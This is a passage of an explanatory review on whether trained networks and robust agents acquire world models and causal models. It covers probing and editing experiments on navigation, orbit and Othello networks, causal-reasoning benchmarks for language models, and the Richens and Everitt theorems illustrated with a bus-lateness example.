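| Random walks | Nearly 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% |

The first network found the shortest route between new pairs of places 97% of the time, but it handled detours very poorly. The random-walk network handled them much better. Even so, when the researchers drew a map from its routes, some streets ran in impossible directions and others passed over neighbouring streets. They also drew a map from correct routes with random mistakes added at the same rate, and that map looked much more like Manhattan.

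Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a good map inside the random-walk network after all. For 99.6% of the intersections, they could detect the taxi's presence from the network's activity at least 90% of the time. They then edited the activity so that it represented the taxi at an intersection next to its destination. For 94% of the intersections they could test, the network chose the correct final turn in more than half of the trials.

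The network's mistakes came mostly from misidentifying its current intersection. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping signals, and on long trips unlike those in training, the signal for a wrong intersection was sometimes stronger than the signal for the correct one. When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the correct signal, the share of trips without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69. So a map reconstructed from an agent's behaviour can be less accurate than the agent's internal map.

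The reply doesn't hold for the other two networks. Only 12.7% and 17.1% of their intersections met the same standard, although these were the networks trained to give efficient directions. Size doesn't explain the difference, because a much smaller network trained on random walks reached 99.7%. Random walks show where every kind of turn leads, including the wrong turns that efficient routes rarely contain. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello, where a network trained on random games did well on both measures and one trained on championship games did badly.

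The training objective also matters. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn. The network reached a compression score of 0.71. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that predicting several turns at once improved compression even with shortest routes.

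### Orbits without gravity

A network might have a good model of one task but fail to use it for another. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this with planets. They trained a network on the orbits in 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted new orbits almost perfectly. The astronomer Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits, because he had worked out that they are ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained them with a law that applies to many other problems:

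F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

To see which kind of knowledge the network had, the researchers trained it further to predict forces. They gave it 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. They then trained it on 10,000 other solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its predictions. The program found a different, nonsensical formula for each of five samples. In one formula, the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. When the researchers ran the same test on a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the program recovered Newton's law every time.

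They tested Othello networks in a similar way. They gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, and trained a network on a small number of labelled games. A network that relies on the board should give the same label to any two games that lead to the same board. A transformer that had already learned Othello scored 0.70 out of 1 on this, no better than one that had not, which scored 0.71. The transformer that had learned Othello tended to give the same label to boards with the same legal moves. This is compatible with the results of the earlier edits, since a network may use the board to choose legal moves without relying on it to learn a new task.

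Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the orbit result to how Vafa and colleagues had presented the data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own symbol, so the network had to learn which bins were adjacent. Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead and added some noise in training. When their network received 100 earlier positions as input, it predicted orbits well, and a linear probe could read the dimensions of the ellipse from it almost perfectly. When the network received only the last two positions, a linear probe could read the force almost perfectly.

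The network learned Kepler's solution when it was given a long stretch of orbit, and something more like Newton's when it was given a short one. Kepler's version also predicted more accurately, so ordinary training didn't favor Newton's. The difference would matter if a comet knocked a planet off course. The force and the last two positions would be enough to work out the new path, but most of the 100 earlier positions would describe the old orbit.

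*The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) attributes this result to the test itself, reporting that the extra training destroyed the network's existing knowledge of forces. After this training, the predicted force on Jupiter pointed roughly opposite to the true force, with a correlation of about −0.9. A probe that left the network unchanged reached a correlation of more than 0.85, though it did worse for Venus and Uranus. But the force depends only on masses and positions, so the probe might have been calculating it from stored positions. The evidence would be more convincing if editing the force represented inside the network also bent the predicted orbit.

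### Counterfactuals about colliding objects

The CLEVRER dataset contains simulated videos of colliding objects and questions about them. Some of the questions are counterfactual, such as which collisions would have happened without the green cube. These resemble the questions psychologists asked about billiard balls. A system introduced with the dataset uses an explicit dynamics module to predict how the objects will move. It answered 42% of the counterfactual questions correctly.

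A network without such a module did far better. David Ding and colleagues, in *Attention over learned object embeddings enables complex visual reasoning* (2020), used attention to relate every object in every frame to all the others and to the words of the question. *Dynamic Visual Reasoning by Learning Differentiable Physics Models from Video and Language* (2021) reports that this network judged 91.4% of the suggested answers to counterfactual questions correctly, and that it judged every suggested answer correctly for 75.6% of the questions.

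This shows that a network can answer counterfactual questions without an explicit causal model, but this network had two advantages. Another network had already divided the frames into objects, which solved part of the problem of finding the variables. It also trained on counterfactual questions with the correct answers, which the makers of the videos got by running the simulation again without the object. No recording of the real world includes such answers. The system in the 2021 paper later overtook this network and got the best overall score. That system fits a physics model to each video and uses it to simulate what would have happened, though the version with the best score also received information about the objects' shapes, colours and materials.

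### Learning to experiment by watching

A network that learns from recordings can't run experiments during training, but it might learn to run them afterwards. Suppose each recording shows an expert facing three levers, one of which opens a door. The expert tries the levers in turn until the door opens, then keeps using the one that worked. In the recordings, the working lever is always the left or middle one. A network that copies this procedure can still discover that the right lever opens a new door, whereas one that copies only the expert's final choice will never try that lever.

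*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen et al., 2023) proves that, under some simplifying assumptions, imitation can teach an agent to find causal links by experiment and then use them. In the paper's simulations, agents trained only on recordings of an expert discovered and used causal links that had never appeared in training. They could also experiment on combinations of variables they had not seen before.

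This doesn't contradict the theorem that records alone rarely reveal the effects of interventions, because the agent gets the missing information from its own experiments once it starts to act. It therefore needs recordings of experiments to learn from, and it must be free to experiment afterwards. In a more complicated world that agents saw as images, they also needed verbal explanations of what each experiment showed. A language model could do something similar after reading a few example experiments with explanations and reasoning.

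Lampinen and colleagues stress that learning by acting can still be much more effective. Imitation also doesn't always teach a general procedure. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes a 2022 study based on the blicket detector, a toy machine that psychologists use with children. The machine lights up when someone places certain objects, called blickets, on it. Agents trained by imitation or by reward learned the arrangements they had seen in training but failed on new ones.

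### The causal parrots objection

Language models have an easier way to answer causal questions, which is to repeat what people have already written about causes. Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, argue that this is all the models do. A model can learn that the words "altitude" and "temperature" go with a certain answer without knowing anything about mountains. They call the source of this knowledge a "meta SCM", a structural causal model whose variables contain facts about other causal models. Text written by people who know these facts contains correlations between them, which the language model learns and repeats. Their tests of the models of the time supported this.

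One answer is to test models on causes that nobody has written about. In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026), Dettki, Wu and Rehder told more than 20 language models that either of two causes could produce an effect, then asked for probabilities. Some versions used everyday subjects such as the weather and the economy, while others replaced the variable names with random strings such as "u8jzPde0Ig". Forty-eight students had answered the everyday versions in an earlier study.

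Explaining away is a good test here because people do it too little. Suppose each of two causes is present half the time and produces the effect with probability 0.8, and something else produces it with probability 0.1. If the effect is present and the second cause is absent, the first is present with probability 0.89. If the second cause is also present, this falls to 0.54, a drop of 0.35. The students' answers dropped by only about 0.1, but they did not have these numbers, so they had no single correct figure to match.

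Most of the language models showed a much larger drop than the students did. When told nothing about the effect, most also treated the two causes as independent, as the instructions said they were, while the students let information about one cause affect their estimate of the other. A simple causal network fitted most models' answers well. The four older models that Dettki and colleagues had tested for *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (2025) did worse, and two of them showed no explaining away.

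These results count against the idea that models only recite facts about familiar causes. However, Dettki and colleagues gave the models the causal relations, as researchers had in the experiments on chimpanzees and mice, so the models didn't have to discover any. The test also favoured following the rules. The models mostly assumed that only the stated causes could produce the effect, while the students allowed for others, which is often wiser in real life. Many models also did less explaining away when the researchers added irrelevant sentences, though reasoning step by step largely fixed this.

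Language models could have learned the rules of causal inference from textbooks, as people do, but applying a general rule to an unfamiliar variable is different from repeating a fact about a familiar one. Counterfactual questions make the difference clearer. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) observes that a model has to notice which premise has changed and then work out what follows. A model that has often read that dropped glasses break may say the glass breaks even if it falls on a cushion.

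### Choosing experiments

Finding an unknown cause is harder than reasoning about a known one. In 2025, GX-Chen and colleagues let language models choose which objects to put on a blicket detector, a machine that is turned on by certain objects called blickets. The machine might need any one blicket (an "or" rule) or two together (an "and" rule). According to *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, the models reliably worked out "or" rules but failed on "and" rules. Adults have the same bias, while young children are more open to either rule.

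*Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026) found that adults did better with "and" rules when they could choose their own tests. Their earlier failures may have come from having to learn from someone else's demonstrations. The language models did not consistently benefit from choosing their own tests, and they did worse on "and" rules than the best people.

Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *ACED*, ran a harder test on newer models in October 2026. Something has gone wrong in a simulated greenhouse, hospital ward or data centre. The model has 15 experiments to find a remedy among about 25 controls, and must also explain what was wrong. The researchers assigned the causal roles at random, so knowing how real greenhouses work is no help. The table shows how far four of the 12 models got in their first run through 54 cases:

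| Model | Tested a control that matters by itself | Tried a remedy that works | Recommended one | Also explained the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94% | 50% | 50% | 41% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91% | 44% | 50% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59% | 39% | 39% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57% | 6% | 2% | 2% |

A model that could only recite written facts could not have solved half of these cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results also show that answering causal questions and finding causes are different skills. It scored up to 90% in a companion test whose questions specified what to compare or decide.

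Some of the failures came from poor record-keeping. The models saw only their latest result and their own notes. When Chen and colleagues let GPT-6 Astra see the full history, the share of cases it fully solved rose from 41% to 56%.

However, an agent can find a working remedy by experiment without knowing why it works, so finding one is not good evidence of a causal model. A simple program that ranked the controls by their correlation with the outcome and then tested them found a remedy in 51% of the cases, about the same as GPT-6 Astra's average of 53%. It did badly at explaining the cause, and the language models also found remedies more often than explanations.

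That approach failed when the problem had two independent causes. The simple program solved none of these cases, and no language model solved more than 6% of them. The models rarely recommended fixing both causes, although an agent with a causal model of the system could have seen that fixing one would account for only part of the loss.

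## 2024: a proof that robust agents must have learned a causal model

Tests on particular networks can show only what those networks learned. Showing that every capable agent must learn a causal model, including agents nobody has built yet, would take a proof. People have often cited a theorem from 1970 as if it were that proof.

### The good regulator theorem

A regulator is anything that keeps a system steady, as a thermostat keeps a room at an even temperature. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to show that regulators have to model what they regulate. They concluded that the brain, which regulates its owner's survival, must form models of its environment.

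Their theorem involves three quantities. S is the state of the system, such as the weather outside. R is the regulator's action, such as how much heat it supplies. Z is the outcome, such as the temperature of the room, and it depends on both. Regulation is successful if the entropy of the outcome is as low as possible:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Entropy measures how unpredictable the outcome is, and is zero if the outcome is always the same. According to the theorem, the simplest regulator that minimizes entropy chooses its action as a function of the system's state, R = h(S).

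The proof starts with a regulator that, in some state, chooses at random between two actions that lead to different outcomes. It could lower the entropy by taking one of them more often, which would make the outcomes less evenly spread. A regulator with the lowest possible entropy must therefore choose, in each state, only between actions that lead to the same outcome, and a simpler regulator would always take the same action in that state.

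Most people mean much more by a "model" than a function of the state. In a building so well insulated that it never needs heating, the best thermostat leaves the heating off whatever the weather. "Always off" is a function of the weather, so this thermostat counts as a model of the weather. A thermostat that chooses at random between two identical heaters can do just as well as one that always uses the same heater, but its action is not a function of the weather. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that some optimal regulators are not models, and call these unnecessarily complex. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* quotes John Wentworth, who writes that Conant and Ashby's claim is "simply false" if making a model means reconstructing a system's variables and structure.

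A low-entropy outcome can also be a bad one. A commenter on Wentworth's *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) gives the example of a regulator meant to keep streets clean. Suppose sweeping leaves the streets clean on nine days out of ten, and doing nothing leaves them full of rubbish every day. The entropy is 0.47 bits with sweeping and zero without it, so the "good" regulator does nothing. Others replied that "good" here only means keeping things regular, and that a suitable choice of Z can turn maximising utility into minimising entropy. The person who suggested this conversion agreed that the original proof does not work with it.

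Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a theorem that does cover every good regulator, but they define a model differently. They call an agent a good regulator if, given a suitable start, it and its surroundings stay within a chosen set of good states forever. An observer can then interpret the agent's internal states as beliefs about its surroundings, and these beliefs change consistently with what the agent senses. The observer supplies this interpretation, and the beliefs may be trivial, which is how they explain simple artificial creatures that do their tasks with no apparent model.

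Wentworth's repair of the theorem uses a stronger definition of a model and gives the regulator a harder task. The regulator must store what it has learned about the system before it finds out which of many games it has to play. If every difference in the system would change the best strategy in some game, the regulator has to store everything it can find out about the system. Richens and Everitt also prove that an agent facing varied demands must have learned a model, but in their proof the environment varies rather than the game.

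### What the agent has to do

Richens and Everitt extend a causal Bayesian network with a decision D, which the agent makes, and the utility U. In the medical example, the decision is the diagnosis. The agent may see only some of the other variables.

The agent then receives a description of a shift, σ, and returns a policy for the new conditions. The shifts are "local" interventions, which change a variable by a rule that depends only on that variable's own value, such as forcing it to one value, adding a fixed amount, or swapping yes and no. Richens and Everitt exclude interventions that would make one variable depend on another, because defining these requires knowing part of the causal graph. For example, Y can't be made to depend on X if Y already causes X, because the graph would then contain a loop.

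Interventions can also be mixed, so that one happens with probability q and another with probability 1 − q. The theorems require the agent to do well under every such mixture and when some of its usual inputs are missing.

The proof also requires that the agent's decision not affect any part of the environment that matters to the utility, and that no single policy be best in every environment. If one were, an agent could follow it without knowing anything about the environment.

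### The three theorems

The first theorem concerns perfect agents. For almost all environments, the best policies under all these shifts determine the causal graph G and the probabilities P for every variable that influences the utility:

{π*_σ for every σ in Σ} → (G, P)

Here π*_σ is the best policy under shift σ, and Σ is the set of all mixtures of local interventions. "Almost all" means that an environment with randomly chosen probabilities and utilities has probability zero of being an exception. One exception is an environment where some variable affects the spread of an outcome but not its average, and the best decision depends only on the average. The agent's policy never depends on that variable, so nothing about the variable can be inferred from the policy.

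The second theorem covers imperfect agents. If the agent's regret is never more than δ, its policies determine an approximate model with probabilities P′ that satisfy:

|P′(vᵢ | paᵢ) − P(vᵢ | paᵢ)| ≤ γ(δ)

The error limit γ(δ) is zero for a perfect agent and grows roughly in proportion to the regret δ when δ is small. The recovered graph may lack some weak arrows, but it contains no false ones.

The third theorem is the converse. Someone who has a causal model with every probability correct to within a small ε can calculate policies whose regret grows in proportion to ε. This holds for any utility that depends on the model's variables, not just the one the agent was trained on.

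Together, the theorems show that an approximate causal model is both necessary and sufficient for low regret under these shifts. Sufficiency is less surprising, and earlier researchers had already proved it for exact models. Everitt had pointed out that causal models seem more powerful than an agent needs for choosing actions. The necessity result answers this point, because the best decisions under all the shifts determine how the variables that influence utility affect one another, including variables the agent never observes. The causal hierarchy theorem rules out learning these effects from observations alone.

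### Guessing whether the bus will be late

A small example shows how decisions can reveal probabilities. The numbers come from *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025), which uses them for a slightly different problem.

Suppose an agent guesses each morning whether a bus will be late. Let A be 1 if the bus is late and 0 otherwise, and let B be 1 if there are roadworks on the route and 0 otherwise. The agent's guess, D, earns a reward of 1 if it equals A and 0 otherwise. The guess has no effect on the bus. An experimenter knows these rewards but not how A and B are related.

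The experimenter first tells the agent that the council has banned roadworks, which is do(B = 0). The agent guesses that the bus will be on time. This shows only that the bus is more likely to be on time than late under the ban. To find out how much more likely, the experimenter mixes in an intervention with a known result, holding the bus at the depot until it is late, which is do(A = 1). The experimenter now tells the agent that the council will ban roadworks with probability q, and that otherwise the depot will hold the bus.

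Without roadworks, the bus is in fact on time with probability 0.7. The average rewards are therefore:

- for guessing "on time", 0.7q
- for guessing "late", 0.3q + (1 − q), or 1 − 0.7q

When q is small, the depot will probably hold the bus, so the agent should guess "late". It should switch to "on time" at q = 5/7 (about 0.714), where the two rewards are equal. The experimenter can find this point by trying many values of q. If these values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the agent will guess "late" for about 71% of them.

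The experimenter doesn't know the 0.7, but can write p for the unknown probability. The switch comes where pq = 1 − pq, so:

p = 1 / (2q) = 1 / (2 × 5/7) = 0.7

Next, the experimenter tells the agent that there will certainly be roadworks, do(B = 1), and the agent guesses "late". The experimenter then mixes in an intervention that guarantees a punctual bus, do(A = 0). The agent switches its guess at q = 5/9, so the chance that the bus is late is 1/(2q) = 0.9. Starting roadworks therefore cuts the chance of a punctual bus from 0.7 to 0.1, so B is a cause of A.

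The agent's guesses can reveal how common roadworks are, although it isn't rewarded for predicting them. Suppose the experimenter leaves the roadworks alone with probability q and otherwise holds the bus, and the agent switches its guess when q is about 0.862. The bus must then be on time on 58% of ordinary days. If b is the share of ordinary days without roadworks, then 0.7b + 0.1(1 − b) = 0.58, so b is 0.8.

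The general proof works backwards in the same way. It starts with a variable that affects the utility directly, then moves to that variable's causes, and then to their causes. Each step uses the probabilities already found. To tell direct causes from distant ones, the proof fixes all the variables off the path to the utility and changes them one at a time.

An agent with an allowed regret of 0.1 need not switch at exactly 5/7. The two guesses' average rewards differ by 0.1 or less when q is between about 0.643 and 0.786, so the agent may guess either way in that range. The experimenter's estimate of the 0.7 chance of a punctual bus could then be between about 0.64 and 0.78. The experimenter can still tell that roadworks matter, because the estimate with roadworks would be between 0 and 0.18. But if roadworks only lowered the chance from 0.7 to 0.6, the estimate with roadworks could be between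 0.55 and 0.67. The two ranges overlap, so the experimenter might have to leave out the arrow.

Richens and Everitt tried the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments. Each had two hidden variables, one of which caused the other, and an agent with two options. When they allowed the agent a regret of up to 30% of the difference between the two options' average utilities before the shift, the method still found the correct arrow in about 90% of the environments, compared with 50% for random guessing. Instead of training the agents, they calculated the best option from the true model and let the agent choose at random whenever the worse option was within the allowed regret. The experiment therefore shows that the method tolerates a good deal of regret, but not that trained agents are robust enough for the method to work on them.

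### Why transfer learning needs the direction of the arrow

In transfer learning, a system trained in one setting has to work in another, with little or no new labelled data. Two common changes are covariate shift, which here means a change to the inputs, and label shift, a change in how common each answer is. Richens and Everitt point out that a system can adapt to both only if it has learned whether the inputs cause the answer or the answer causes the inputs.

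The medical assistant's records show why. They could come from a disease that leads people to take painkillers, or from painkillers that cause the disease. Suppose that doctors then prescribe painkillers to everyone, or that an epidemic infects two people in three regardless of anything else about them:

| Shift | Whom the assistant must diagnose | Share who are ill if the disease leads people to take painkillers | Share who are ill if painkillers cause the disease |
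|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets painkillers | People taking painkillers | 10%, so "healthy" is best | 64%, so "ill" is best |
| An epidemic infects two people in three | People not taking painkillers | 33%, so "healthy" is best | 67%, so "ill" is best |

In the first version of the epidemic, most newly ill people start taking painkillers, so the people who don't take them are still mostly healthy. In the second, becoming ill doesn't affect who takes painkillers, so the epidemic also spreads among people who don't take them.

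More records from the original setting can't determine the causal direction, so the assistant needs either an extra assumption about the mechanisms or some data from the new setting. Those data don't always need to include who is ill. In the epidemic, the share of people taking painkillers rises from 12.5% to 57.5% if the disease leads people to take them, but stays at 12.5% if painkillers cause the disease.

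Theorems about when causal discovery is possible therefore also limit transfer learning. According to a slide from Everitt's talk, if it is impossible to learn the causal model, it is impossible to generalise. That is true for a system that must handle every shift in the theorem, but a system that faces a narrower range of shifts may not need to know the direction of the arrow. For example, if only 2% of people had a standing prescription, the best rule would be to diagnose people who take painkillers as ill, whichever way the arrow pointed. This may partly explain why ordinary predictors did so well in Nastl and Hardt's tests, where the changes between domains came from real data.

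### Objections to the assumptions

The theorems apply only to extremely robust agents, which must cope with every local intervention on every variable that influences the utility, including variables they can't observe. The robot policies that failed when someone moved the camera fall far short of this standard, so the theorems don't show whether those policies contain a causal model.

Richens and Everitt reply that a looser regret limit makes only some causal relations unrecoverable. They therefore expect an agent robust to fewer shifts to have some causal knowledge, though less than a full model. They did not prove this, but it is plausible and holds in the bus example. Suppose the agent adapts when roadworks start or stop but not when someone interferes with the bus itself. Its guess still changes from "on time" to "late" when roadworks start, which shows that roadworks affect the bus.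 But without interventions on the bus, the experimenter can't work out both the 0.7 and the 0.1.

The proof also assumes that the agent is told which shift has occurred, while real agents have to find out through their senses. Richens and Everitt argue that this does not weaken the result, because being told makes the task easier. An agent that can do without the description could ignore it, so agents that aren't told need at least the same knowledge as agents that are.

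The logic is sound, but the theorem covers fewer uninformed agents than this reply might suggest, because regret compares an agent with the best policy for the shift that happened. Suppose the bus agent isn't told whether the depot will hold the bus or someone will guarantee that it is on time, and can't observe anything relevant. It has to make the same guess in both cases, so its regret in one of them is 1, the worst possible. An agent that isn't told about a shift can meet the theorem's conditions only if it observes enough to work out how to respond.

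*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) presents a way to plan in that situation. A POMDP is a standard description of a decision problem in which the agent can't see the whole state of the world. The agent keeps a joint estimate of the state and which shift has occurred, and the paper shows that this preserves the mathematical structure that a standard family of planning methods relies on. But the agent has a causal model from the start, so the paper shows how such a model can help with unknown shifts without showing that an agent needs one.

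The proof also assumes that the experimenter knows the utility. If the agent earned 2 for a correct "on time" and 1 for a correct "late", a switch at 5/7 would mean that the chance of a punctual bus was about 0.47, not 0.7, so an experimenter who assumed the wrong rewards would recover the wrong model. The experimenter does need a known score on which the agent does well under all the shifts, but doesn't need to know what the agent is "really" trying to do. Developers usually have such a score, because they choose what to train the system on.

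Knowing the score also makes this a result about what an agent must learn. Older theorems, such as the statistician Leonard Savage's from 1954, derive a utility and a set of beliefs from an agent's choices, provided that the choices are consistent in certain ways. Richens and colleagues observe that one could probably find a utility and a world model that fit even an agent that acts at random. Such an agent doesn't have to learn anything about the world. A model that fits an agent's choices could therefore be completely false, whereas the model in Richens and Everitt's theorem has to match the real environment because the agent scores well in it.

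The condition that decisions must not affect the environment allows for diagnosing a disease but excludes treating it, along with most actions by robots and game players. Richens and Everitt expected that they could drop this condition, since it mainly simplified their proofs, and from 2025 other researchers proved versions of the result without it.

Finally, some shifts are not interventions. Suppose the medical assistant moves to a clinic that keeps records only of people who felt ill enough to come in. Nobody has intervened on the disease or the symptoms, but the records now cover a biased selection of people. Richens and Everitt reply that mixtures of interventions can produce any probability distribution over the environment's existing variables, because one can force all the variables to particular values and choose each combination as often as the distribution requires. They also point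 out that the theorem assumes the agent can handle at least the shifts these mixtures produce, and allows that it may meet others.

This protects the theorem but limits which agents it covers. An agent might handle every biased sample and new variable it meets, yet do badly under some of the theorem's stranger interventions. The theorem would not apply to that agent, however capable it was in practice.

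### Storing 0.7 or storing 5/7

Even if an agent satisfies every assumption, the theorem shows only that its causal model can be recovered. Nothing inside the agent has to resemble that model. This is the most serious objection to reading the theorem as a claim about how agents think.

Two agents guess whether a bus will be late. The first stores three probabilities: 0.7 that the bus is on time without roadworks, 0.1 that it is on time with them, and 0.8 that there are no roadworks that day. It calculates each guess from these. The second stores only the points at which to switch guesses: 0.714 when roadworks are banned, 0.556 when they are certain, and 0.862 when nobody interferes with them. Both agents make the same guesses in all three cases, so the experimenter recovers the same model from both. But only the first contains a causal model. That model is explicit if designers put the probabilities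 there, and implicit if the agent learned to store and use them in training.

Editing the agents would show the difference. Suppose a researcher changes the first agent's 0.7 to 0.4, as if the bus had become less reliable when the road is clear. Its estimate for an ordinary day falls from 0.58 to 0.34, so it now guesses "late" on ordinary days too. The change affects every guess that depends on that mechanism. If the researcher instead changes the second agent's 0.714, its guesses on ordinary days stay the same. The experiments on Othello-GPT used this kind of test, which requires access to the inside of the network, whereas the theorem uses only behaviour.

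Richens and Everitt stress that their theorem holds regardless of how an agent was trained or designed. Because it covers both a table of switching points and a network that calculates with probabilities, it can't be used to determine which of the two an agent contains.

There is a reasonable argument that a robust agent would have to be more like the first one, because a table of switching points quickly becomes enormous. If an environment has 20 yes-or-no variables with at most three direct causes each, a causal model needs no more than 160 probabilities. But for each variable there are 524,288 ways to set the other 19, which makes more than 10 million cases, not counting mixtures of interventions. No network could be trained on every case in a larger environment, so it would need a compact way to calculate its answers, and a causal model is an obvious candidate. However, this argument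 relies on limits to memory and training that are not part of the theorem. It also doesn't rule out other compact calculations that give nearly the same answers.

The difference matters when the goal changes. Suppose the agents now earn 2 for a correct "on time". With roadworks banned and the bus otherwise held, they should switch at about 0.48 instead of 0.71. The first agent can calculate the new switching point from its stored probabilities. The second has no entry for the new rewards, though an experimenter who had recovered the model from its old guesses could work out the answer.

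Richens and Everitt suggest that causal models could explain how training on a narrow goal leads to general competence, since an accurate model is enough to find good policies for any goal in the same environment. This follows only if the agent itself can use the model, and it may not be able to. A network that Vafa and colleagues trained on planetary orbits predicted them almost perfectly but did badly when they trained it further to predict forces.

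The word "learned" should also be read carefully, because the formal definition of the agent specifies which policy it ends up with after each shift, but not how it gets there. Richens and Everitt left this open so that the mathematics would also cover systems that receive new data after a shift. One of their examples is a doctor who adapts to a changed group of patients by trying treatments at random and watching the results.

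A bus agent could do the same. After each shift it could try both guesses for a few months, keep whichever earned more and forget everything else. Its final guesses would switch at 5/7 and 5/9, and an experimenter who collected them could recover the whole model. But the agent would never have known the model at any one time. The causal information would come from the data it gathered after each shift.

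Richens and Everitt therefore consider an agent that adapts at once, using only what it already knows and the description of the shift. The information that determines the causal model must then already be in the agent. It could have come from training data or from assumptions the designers built in, and the theorem doesn't distinguish between these sources. The claim that robust agents "must have learned" a causal model means that an agent could not respond so well to so many described changes unless it had this information in some form.

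That is weaker than saying the agent reasons about causes, but it is still useful. Engineers already use neural networks to control systems they don't fully understand, such as the hot plasma in fusion experiments. Richens and Everitt argue that if such a controller is robust enough, people can extract a readable causal model of the system from the controller's behaviour. This would work whether the controller stores probabilities or switching points.

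This matters more for questions of responsibility. Richens and Everitt note that formal definitions of harm, deception and intent rely on causal models, and Everitt concludes in his slides that ascribing intent to robust agents is reasonable. Suppose a medical system recommends a drug that harms a patient, and the causal model recovered from the system's behaviour includes an arrow from the drug to the harm. The system's policy then accounts for this effect across the shifts covered by the theorem. Researchers would have to look inside the system to find out whether it represented the harm when it made this particular recommendation.

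## 2025 to 2026: agents that change their surroundings and pursue many goals

The 2024 proof left out agents whose decisions affect their environment, such as most robots and game players. Researchers have since extended the theory to these agents in two ways. One keeps the changing conditions of the original proof but lets the agent's decisions affect the environment. The other keeps the environment fixed and varies the agent's goals.

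### Decisions with consequences

In a "mediated" task, a decision changes something in the environment, which then affects the score. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves that, in these tasks too, agents that can adapt to distribution shifts must have learned a causal model. An earlier workshop paper by Ceriscioli and Mohan gives the example of an AI system that controls a garden sprinkler. The system knows the month, which affects the chance of rain. Rain and the sprinkler both wet the grass. The system is rewarded for wet grass and penalized for running the sprinkler.

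An experimenter can use switching points here much as in the bus example. Suppose wet grass earns 1 and running the sprinkler costs 0.4. The sprinkler always wets the grass, and without it the grass is wet only if it rains. Running the sprinkler is then worth 0.6, and leaving it off is worth the chance of rain. In April it rains on 30% of days, so the system runs the sprinkler. An experimenter who doesn't know the 30% tells the system that it is April, and that someone will force it to rain with probability 1 − q. The chance of rain is now 0.3q + (1 − q), or 1 − 0.7q. This equals 0.6 when q is about 0.571, and the system changes its decision there. The experimenter can work backwards:

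chance of rain in April = 1 − 0.4 / q = 1 − 0.4 / 0.571 ≈ 0.3

The calculation works only because the experimenter already knew how the sprinkler affects the grass. The algorithm in the workshop paper assumes that the experimenter knows the score and has a complete list of variables, with no hidden common causes. The experimenter must also know what the agent sees, what its decision directly affects, what else affects those things, and the mechanism that produces each of them. In the sprinkler example, this knowledge already supplies every arrow, so the algorithm mainly has to find the chance of rain in each month. In a larger environment, it would still have to find the arrows further from the decision.

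The sprinkler example shows why some of this knowledge has to come from outside. Suppose that on dry days the grass is wet 80% of the time with the sprinkler on and never with it off. The figures might instead be 90% and 10% if there is sometimes dew. The sprinkler adds 80 percentage points in both cases, so the best decisions are the same under every shift. A perfectly robust system would have to know how much difference the sprinkler makes, but not how often the grass is wet.

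The algorithm also needs a perfect agent, and its running time grows very quickly. In the worst case, the number of steps includes the term n³b²ⁿ, where n is the number of variables and b is the number of values each can take. For 20 yes-or-no variables, this term is about 9 × 10¹⁵.

If several agents share an environment, one robust agent can be enough to recover the causal model. The experimenter questions only that agent and treats the other agents' decisions as ordinary variables whose mechanisms are fixed policies. The recovered model then gives the best policy for every other agent under any shift. But real drivers or traders might change their policies when conditions change, which would violate the assumption that those policies are fixed.

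Ceriscioli and Mohan also cover tasks that continue over time and in which the agent sees only part of the state. Their algorithm uses two copies of each variable, one for the present step and one for the previous step. Two steps are enough to describe all the others if the mechanisms never change, but if they do change, the algorithm can miss an arrow. For example, if both steps are days in the rainy season, when the soil is already soaked, irrigation seems to have no effect on soil moisture, although it has a large effect in the dry season.

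All these results assume that someone tells the agent which shift has occurred. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, from February 2026, presents a method that lets an agent with a causal model infer the shift from its observations. The paper's example is a delivery rover that moves from a mild climate to a place where friction and visibility differ. Suppose the rover initially assigns equal probability to icy and dry roads, and its model says that wheels slip on half of icy stretches but only a tenth of dry ones. After one slip, the probability of ice is 83%, and after a second it is 96%. Different interventions can produce the same data, though, so the rover may never learn exactly what changed.

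### Goals with many steps

Richens and colleagues ask what an agent must know to pursue many goals in one environment. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in. The agent can get from any state to any other, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes.

The simplest goal is to reach a certain state or take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of n such sub-goals, where n is the goal's depth. A goal may also let the agent choose between sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine in a series of steps or find an engineer and raise the alarm.

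The failure rate δ compares the agent with the best possible one:

P(agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent achieves it)

If the best robot could deal with the broken machine 80% of the time, a robot with a failure rate of 0.1 must do so at least 72% of the time.

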